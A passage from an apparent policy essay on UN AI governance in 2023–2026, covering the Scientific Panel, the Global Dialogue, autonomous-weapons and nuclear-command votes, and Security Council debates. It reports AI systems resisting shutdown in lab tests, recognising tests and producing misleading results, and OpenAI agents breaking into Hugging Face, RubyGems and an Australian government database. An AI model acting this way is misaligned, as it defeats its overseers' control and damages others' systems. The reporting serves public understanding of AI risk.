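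| | IAEA | Panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty, in force since 1957 | A General Assembly resolution |
| Members | About 180 states, with a 35-member Board of Governors | 40 individual experts; the Dialogue is open to all governments and other interested groups |
| Subject | Peaceful nuclear work, and any diversion of material to weapons | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
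| Source of facts | States' declarations, inspections, samples, seals and cameras | Existing research |
| Right to enter a site | Yes, where a state has signed an agreement | None |
| Standards | Writes nuclear safety standards | None, and the Panel may not prescribe policy |
| Response to a breach | The Board can report a state to the Security Council | None; the Panel updates the General Assembly up to twice a year |
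| Practical help | Reactor safety, cancer treatment, farming | Encourages other UN agencies to use its findings in capacity-building |
| Staff | About 2,500 | Secretariat staff with other duties |
| Money | Compulsory dues from member states, plus voluntary funds | Existing UN budgets, plus voluntary funds |

The third row is odd because IAEA safeguards exist mainly to detect when a civilian programme turns military, and that is the one subject the Panel cannot examine. Even with inspectors, a body with the Panel's mandate could not investigate a defence ministry's use of a civilian model.

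With more money, the Panel could hire engineers and run its own tests on published models, if governments dropped the restriction to existing research. It still could not enter a company's data centre, and none of the 2025 drafts would have allowed it to.

### The vote on the forty members

Guterres proposed forty people for the Scientific Panel early in 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, for terms starting on 12 February. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Seventy-two of the 193 member states did not vote.

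The United States objected more to the bodies themselves than to the people involved. Its delegate expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and she objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot do either, because its reports are non-binding and may not prescribe policy. The objection is hard to defend as a description of resolution 79/325, but it makes more sense as a warning about what the bodies might become.

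America's usual allies did not follow its lead. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the Panel in a statement joined by Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine. Ukraine abstained from the vote, citing "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the man's links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, were a possible conflict of interest. Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that a vote had taken place at all.

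The Panel's supporters wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and then to publish those rules.

The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most of any country, although the United States voted against the Panel. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs.

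### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and launched its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning, according to its web page, is that existing safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

In its report's executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers AI's capabilities, benefits and spread before turning to the risks. It starts with harms that have already happened, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals, and deaths linked to "sycophantic" chatbots, which agree with users whether or not they are right. The Panel then says that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

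One risk is misuse by private individuals with little skill, in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The other is loss of control. The Panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Evidence is accumulating that AI agents already violate instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The Panel also cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

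This is far more specific than anything in the four texts of 2024, but it is still careful. The summary contains no probability, no date, no estimate of how many people a catastrophe might kill, and neither the word "existential" nor "extinction". The strongest verb it uses with "catastrophic" is "may".

At the launch, the co-chairs went further than the summary. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) quotes Bengio as warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a weaker claim than a forecast of harm, and news summaries often miss the difference. Ressa came closest to speaking of extinction when she called the risks to societies, security and "the human species" already "too high", though she did not explain how she had weighed them.

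It is unknown how many of the forty members would sign Ressa's sentence. The report's disclaimer describes "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. So the group backs the sentence about catastrophic outcomes, but there is no record of who had doubts. Britain's request in February for published rules on disagreement was meant to address this kind of uncertainty.

The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They need evidence to make good decisions, but AI moves so fast that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act on it. The Panel is non-prescriptive, and this is about as close as it can get to urging precaution. Guterres had no such restriction, and at the launch he told governments "do not wait".

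### Geneva, July 2026

Five days later the Panel presented its findings at the first full Global Dialogue, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The United States' vote in February had evidently not deterred other governments from taking part.

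In his opening speech, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI. On the second day, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired one of the discussions, said that two moments had stood out to her, this request and Ressa's use of real cases, according to the United Nations transcript.

The co-chairs' summary records what they took the meeting as a whole to agree on. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out its four "areas of emerging convergence":

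1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and infrastructure still shape who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
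4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

The four areas of convergence include neither frontier AI nor loss of control, although the Panel had told the same meeting that reliable methods of control were lacking. Risks appear once in the list, as something to weigh against opportunities. I doubt that the co-chairs were hiding a consensus on the Panel's finding. Their list closely follows the resolution's terms, which steer the Dialogue towards development. The third area also covers a subject on which Guterres, Ressa and many ministers could cite actual cases.

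Governments agreed no text in Geneva because resolution 79/325 asked only for a summary of the first Dialogue, written by the co-chairs. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists a "moderated plenary exchange" as the last working session, followed by a closing ceremony. Any "convergence" is the co-chairs' observation, which no delegation had to accept.

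The second Dialogue should be a better test. It takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres will have left office four months earlier. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings". The Panel will publish its next annual report in time for the meeting, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" in planning the consultations. Whether the common understandings include loss of control will depend partly on whether the co-chairs take that advice.

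### The September brief on loss of control

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, before its next annual report was due and the day before Guterres's farewell address to the Assembly. The brief covers the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct ...".

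The word "reliably" makes this definition broad, because it covers a system that its operators can usually, but not always, stop. Loss of control in the Panel's sense can therefore be brief, partial and repairable, and need not mean the end of humanity.

Bengio explained the choice of incident by citing researchers' long-standing argument that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system outside a laboratory. The Panel's first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

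The Panel "does not predict severe loss of control" and gives no figure for its likelihood, but it also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. It finds that stopping this incident is "no assurance" that people can keep control of today's agents, let alone more capable ones. The release does not mention extinction, but it describes the safeguards as "unravelling" and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

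"Collective security" is a politically sensitive phrase at the UN because it refers to the Security Council's responsibilities. The Panel is not allowed to write about military AI, but it can note that a civilian AI failure might spread across borders. In doing so, it came close to exceeding its mandate but stayed within it.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the Panel for treating the breach mainly as a mysterious technical problem in the model. They argued that the company's oversight and the environment in which it ran the agents were at fault, and that the Panel's approach sidelined the established remedy of corporate liability. They also questioned why the Panel had chosen this case over other incidents, and criticised the Panel's own lack of transparency.

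Part of the criticism seems overstated. The Panel treats poor security as the default explanation and the immediate lesson, and the measures it looks at are incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which aviation and medicine already use. Poor security and misalignment are also compatible explanations, since a misaligned agent could escape more easily from a careless company. The criticism of the emphasis is fairer. The Panel calls the agents' behaviour the graver concern, which will help a government looking for someone to hold responsible less than the law of negligence would. The critics also have a point about opacity, which Britain had raised seven months earlier.

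### The three questions for resolution 79/325

| | Resolution 79/325 | Geneva co-chairs' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the danger? | No. It mentions "risks" and "robust human oversight" | Not in its four areas of convergence |
| Does it create what Guterres asked for? | In part: a scientific panel and a yearly meeting, without powers to monitor or regulate | No; it calls for more cooperation |
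| Support and legal force | Adopted without a vote. It sets up UN bodies but obliges no state to act on their work | The co-chairs' own text; no state adopted it, and it has no legal force |

As with the Compact, whether the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue met Guterres's requests depends on which request is meant. When he asked for common baselines for frontier AI in July 2026, both bodies existed, but neither had the power to set them.

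The Panel's own publications do name loss of human control as a danger. However, the July report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official views of any government or of the UN, and ministers can cite the September brief or ignore it. Still, a government that wants to write "loss of control" into a UN text can now use a definition from a body that 117 states voted to appoint. Negotiators had no such definition in 2024.

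### Russia's resolution in the Second Committee

In 2025 governments dropped both the Assembly resolution on AI governance and the negotiated declaration from the terms of the Dialogue. Nevertheless, in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Some reports give 42 abstentions and others 47.

Russia did much better than in September 2024, when the Assembly blocked its amendment to the Pact for the Future by 143 votes to 7. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier vote was on a procedural motion and put the whole Pact at stake. But the 79 states in favor were fewer than half of the members, while China's resolution on capacity-building had more than 140 co-sponsors. At least 99 states voted against or abstained.

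The full Assembly must also vote on the text. In November, 79 of the 136 votes cast were in favour, or 58 per cent, which would be enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. If adopted, the text would have the same legal force as the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024, but much less support among member states.

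## Autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear weapons

Governments split 79 to 57 over Russia's text on AI governance. Such splits are rare on civilian AI but routine on weapons. In autumn 2025 the First Committee, which handles disarmament, put 49 of its 63 proposals to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

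In July 2023, Guterres asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and to agree that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Large majorities in the General Assembly have since voted for texts on both subjects. But by early December 2026 governments had not begun to negotiate the treaty, so they will miss his deadline. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the Assembly's text on AI in nuclear command.

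### What the treaty would ban

Guterres told the Security Council that the treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. This law, also called the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off any attack that would harm civilians out of proportion to its military value. Because Guterres joined the two conditions with "and", on a strict reading the ban would not cover a weapon that works unsupervised but that a commander could still use lawfully.

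Many governments similarly want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the others, for instance by limiting what a weapon may attack by itself, where, or for how long. Some guns that defend warships against missiles have selected targets automatically for decades, and few governments want to ban them.

The proposed ban would also leave out much of what people now call killer robots. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, cites drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan to argue for a treaty. A human pilot steers many of those drones to their targets, so they would stay legal. Piloted and autonomous drones are becoming harder to tell apart, because manufacturers now add software that can finish an attack after the enemy has jammed the pilot's radio link.

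### Consensus in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols each cover one kind of weapon, such as landmines or incendiary weapons. In 1995 governments added one banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used such lasers in war on any scale. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like to repeat that success.

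The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a decision. They began talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. In 2018 and 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At the review conference of December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, as The Japan Times (2021) reported.

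Two years later the parties asked the expert group to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding protocol or a political declaration with no legal force, so governments that disagreed about whether it should be binding could accept the same mandate. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page from the monitoring team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. A year later more than 70 countries held this view.

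The expert group agreed on a text in September 2026, but the full conference was to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, which named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. The group said Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the efforts to start them.

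### Votes in New York

The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The General Assembly offered a way around this, and it also includes more than 60 countries that have not joined the CCW. In November 2023 its First Committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt's delegate told the meeting that an algorithm "must not be in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The full Assembly has adopted a resolution on these weapons every December since.

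| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by Guterres on governments' views |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Talks in New York in 2025, open to all states |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A call on CCW parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations" |

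In the First Committee's October 2026 vote, 163 states supported the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's count was 156 a year earlier.

Small changes in these totals mean little, because they depend partly on who is in the room. In 2024 the count rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The change in the American vote matters more. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which the Biden administration could accept because they created no rules, but opposed the 2025 one. India, which had objected in 2023 that the Assembly would duplicate the work in Geneva, stopped voting against the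 resolutions.

Voting also let the sponsors keep wording that their opponents disliked. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia called for votes on the resolution or parts of it, and the Assembly voted separately on eleven paragraphs. No paragraph received more than five votes against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Under consensus, a single objection could have removed any of them.

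The sponsors still did not use their majority to start treaty negotiations. In 2024 they secured discussions, and in 2025 they sent the matter back to the CCW with a request to finish its work. The General Assembly thus served mainly to put pressure on the CCW. Many supporters wanted the military powers inside any treaty, and those powers preferred the CCW, where they could block one. The 164 votes in 2025 therefore measure support for continuing the talks, not for banning any weapon.

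The Pact for the Future of September 2024 had already left out Guterres's deadline. Governments promised to "advance with urgency" the expert group's discussions, with the aim of developing an instrument, but did not promise a treaty, a ban or negotiations. They again used the phrase "without prejudging its nature" to describe the instrument.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Deen reports that Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument "with clear prohibitions and restrictions".

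Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, told Deen that Russia had blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

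After talks that ran into early Saturday, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said they had dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. He expected the next stage to determine which weapons governments could forbid under the law of war and which they could only regulate.

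Headlines about the result ranged from an open path to a dead end. The change of verb is probably the less serious loss, because in 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty five years later. The more serious loss is that the 2026 mandate, unlike the cybercrime one, doesn't specify a convention and leaves open whether the result will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Those governments also keep their veto over the content.

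Xinhua reported that on 24 November, three days after the conference closed, Guterres again asked governments to urgently launch treaty negotiations. He will leave office with his deadline missed. The earliest date for an agreed text is now 2028. If the text is a CCW protocol, it will enter into force only after twenty states accept it. The protocol banning blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force.

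#### Leaving Geneva

Rauf thinks that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to pursue them outside the CCW if the next two years bring little progress there. Governments have done this before, after weak results in Geneva. Canada led the talks that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Norway started the Oslo Process, which led to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. The General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which had 74 parties by October 2025.

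None of these treaties includes the United States, Russia or China. Supporters reply that a ban can still discourage manufacturers and make the weapons harder to justify publicly, and that a treaty with 100 members is better than none. But the objection has grown stronger recently. By late 2025 several countries intended to leave the landmine treaty, most of them neighbours of Russia that no longer wanted to give up a weapon Russia uses. Poland abstained in the Assembly's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons. A government that expects to face such weapons in battle has a strong reason to stay out of a treaty that its likely enemy will not join.

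### Human control of nuclear weapons

In July 2023 Guterres urged governments to agree that human agency and control "are essential for nuclear weapons and should never be withdrawn". He set no date and did not ask for a treaty.

The principle is hard to apply because a decision to fire a nuclear weapon depends on a long chain of equipment. Nuclear command, control and communications includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the computers that help plan a response, and the links that carry a leader's order. A state could use AI in any of these without letting it launch a weapon. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and had a few minutes to think, so he was able to report it as a malfunction. A leader whose only information about an attack comes from AI might formally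 make the decision but have no practical way to question that information.

#### What the nuclear powers have promised

Several nuclear powers accepted a version of the principle before Guterres asked. In June 2022, Britain said it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. The United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review that October to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting and ending nuclear use. In a joint paper for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the systems that supply a leader's information.

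The United States had adopted this principle for itself and also included the sentence in a declaration on military AI that it published in February 2023. While recruiting supporters, it dropped the sentence from the revised declaration, which it launched with more than 40 other governments that November.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China published a matching account. The two countries have the world's leading AI industries, and their governments had agreed on little else about military AI. But they signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and their statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not systems that misinform the person deciding. After the meeting, Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council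 without an equivalent public pledge.

The Pact for the Future, which governments had adopted two months earlier, contains nothing on AI in nuclear command.

#### Resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI as a whole to the Assembly in 2024. That December the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and 5 abstentions. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia in voting against it.

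In July 2023, Guterres asked for a multilateral process to develop "norms, rules and principles" on military uses of AI. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss his report, existing and emerging proposals for rules, and next steps. The states have no mandate to write rules there.

#### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It "demanded" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems, including any that use AI, until they have eliminated all nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom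 and the United States.

Three of these governments had already promised to keep humans in control. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against all three of that year's resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command, but Britain and France opposed only the one on nuclear command. Their objection must therefore have concerned something particular to that text, and its wording suggests some likely reasons.

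The Assembly demanded human control over entire systems, while the three Western powers had promised it only for actions critical to a decision. Using AI to sort radar data or protect military networks would be easier to reconcile with that promise than with the resolution. Each government also decides for itself what its promise requires, and might not want the Assembly to define it. The clause about eliminating nuclear weapons also tied the resolution to a long dispute over disarmament. Reaching Critical Will reports that, in the same session, the three powers had jointly called for votes on several disarmament texts, including one on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons.

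These are reasonable objections to the text, but they don't fully explain a vote against it. A state that supported the principle but disliked the wording could have abstained, as 44 states did. China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, did not vote against it.

Guterres raised the matter again in the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua, he said the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone" for as long as the weapons exist. This position is narrower than the Assembly's demand and close to what Biden and Xi had accepted. In the same speech he objected to bringing AI into nuclear command at all, which went further than both the Assembly's demand and the Biden-Xi position.

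### The law of war and existential risk

The two requests relate differently to the dangers Guterres cited from scientists in 2023. In the debate on autonomous weapons, "human control" means that a person can judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for it afterwards. The main concerns are civilian deaths, accountability and the idea that a machine should not decide to kill someone. An autonomous weapon could raise all of these concerns while working as intended, so none of them depends on loss of control in the researchers' sense.

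Concerns about autonomous weapons and existential AI risk overlap somewhat. In its resolutions on autonomous weapons, the Assembly has expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to armed groups. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides might escalate a fight faster than commanders could intervene, and the risk would be gravest between nuclear powers. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that his country's conflict with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). If an AI system escaped control, a ban would also leave it fewer weapons to seize. But governments have not argued for the treaty mainly on these grounds, and a treaty on conventional weapons would do nothing about a civilian model that hacks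 computers or helps someone make a pathogen.

Human control of nuclear weapons relates much more directly to existential risk. Governments said in the Pact that nuclear war could threaten humanity's existence, and AI in the command chain might make such a war more likely. Even a mediocre system with no goals of its own could create this danger by misreading a radar signal. So a government can support human control of nuclear weapons even if it regards the 2023 extinction statement as science fiction.

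| | Autonomous weapons | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Does the adopted text name the danger? | No. The Assembly named an arms race and proliferation; the 2026 mandate in Geneva concerns an instrument of unspecified kind | In part. The 2025 resolution demands human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, but does not refer to AI in general |
| Does it create what Guterres asked for? | No. There is no treaty, and negotiations have not begun | Largely, since he asked for agreement on a principle, though most nuclear-armed states rejected the text |
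| Who supported it, and with what legal force? | 164 to 6 in 2025, as a recommendation. The CCW's parties agreed by consensus to talks in 2027 and 2028 | 118 to 9, as a recommendation. Biden and Xi made a narrower statement with no legal force |

The measures that committed governments to the least won the most support. In 2025, 167 states voted to exchange views on military AI and 164 to encourage the talks on autonomous weapons, while 118 voted to demand human control of nuclear command. In November 2026, 98 supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. These counts come from different meetings with different members, so they are only roughly comparable. The nuclear vote is still the most useful for judging how governments respond to existential danger, because 118 states accepted firm language that most nuclear-armed states opposed. Those 118 had advantages that advocates of controlling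 frontier AI lack. Everyone already knew what nuclear weapons could do, and the demand required nothing of states without them.

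## The Security Council's debates on AI

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, while the General Assembly could only recommend human control of nuclear weapons and talks on autonomous weapons. Council members discussed AI at five formal meetings between July 2023 and November 2026 without adopting a resolution or presidential statement on it.

| Date | Convener | Stated subject | Main briefers | Text adopted on AI |
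|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | AI's opportunities and risks for international peace and security | Guterres; Jack Clark, Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI, under the general item on peace and security | Guterres; Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | None |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI, under the same item | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi, Stanford | None |
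| 23 September 2026 | France | AI and international security | Bengio; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | None |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia, as president | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change | Guterres | None |

Each Council member presides for a month, in English alphabetical order, and the president usually chooses the theme of a special meeting. AI therefore reached the Council whenever a government that cared about it held the presidency, and the other members only had to attend. Members also met informally to discuss AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a session on AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to Security Council Report, and on 2 September 2026 members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Neither of these informal formats can produce a Council decision.

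### Three meetings before the summer of 2026

Britain announced the first meeting, whose title mentioned both opportunities and risks, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). According to Glenn's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023), the scientist Yi Zeng said that people needed both near-term and long-term strategies to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked governments not to leave control of AI to private companies.

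The permanent members mostly talked about misuse. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, feared that terrorists would exploit AI, according to VOA. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) reported that he also said AI should not become a "runaway horse". That image is closer to loss of control than to misuse. The American deputy ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, warned against using AI to censor and repress people. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, who chaired the meeting, said AI could strengthen or disrupt strategic stability, the balance that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

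Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether AI was a matter for the Council and wanted experts to discuss it for several years first, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). His objection had some merit in 2023, when nobody could name a threat to peace that an AI system had caused by itself.

Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired the second meeting. The briefers included Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of AI extinction risk. Britain's deputy ambassador praised Guterres's "consistent campaign" to draw attention to AI (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). China's Fu Cong said AI was "not a cake for a small group of people" and opposed "discriminatory barriers" (Zhang, 2024, *China’s envoy*). He probably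 meant American limits on chip exports, which the Biden administration had tightened that month. China has made some version of this complaint at every AI meeting since.

In September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. He repeated Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub and added that it might grow into "a predator that devours us". Bengio, speaking by video, said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that "scientists still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". Yejin Choi prioritized access to AI and called for smaller systems that learn from less data. These remarks come from the UN's summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

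Among the permanent members' representatives, the summary quotes only the American delegate on existential risk, and he dismissed it. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "dangers to progress", and argued that broad regulation concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Bengio had warned the same meeting about concentrated power, but he saw it as a reason for more government oversight.

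The other four permanent members said little about losing control of AI. France's delegate wanted AI to serve peace and the common good. According to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, expected a flood of "super-powerful AI" and saw one way forward, "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said a consensus on global AI governance was urgently needed, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Russia's delegate talked about jobs and the digital divide.

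On 31 December 2025, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. Slovenia wrote it as its term ended, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement is not binding and isn't a Council document. France was the only permanent member to join.

### France's case for the Council's involvement

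France used its presidency in September 2026 to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Recent incidents had strengthened its case. According to Hugging Face's forensic count, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into its systems in July. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

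France argued that AI falls within the Council's mandate because it gives more people access to dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Dual-use expertise is knowledge that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

The Council has acted on this sort of danger before. In resolution 1540 of 2004, which was not a response to a particular war, it affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace, and obliged all states to pass laws keeping those weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A government could cite the resolution as a precedent for binding rules on AI models that help people make pathogens.

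The precedent fits loss of control less well because Resolution 1540 is about people who want to do harm, whereas in the July break-in nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's paper *Aware but Unwired* argues that governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and conduct that can be attributed to them, while AI brings in private companies and systems that outsiders can't easily observe. It also finds that nobody has worked out how AI fits Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which the Council decides whether a threat to peace exists before imposing sanctions or other binding measures.

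The Australian case suggests an answer to part of this problem. A company's product had entered a foreign government's computers, which is easier to recognise as an international matter than a break-in at a private firm. But it was still a data breach, not a threat to peace, and Australia's government had ordinary diplomatic and legal remedies.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the debate, addressed risks beyond misuse. He compared AI with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Shang and Tan reported that he also said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks.

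### What the four briefers asked for

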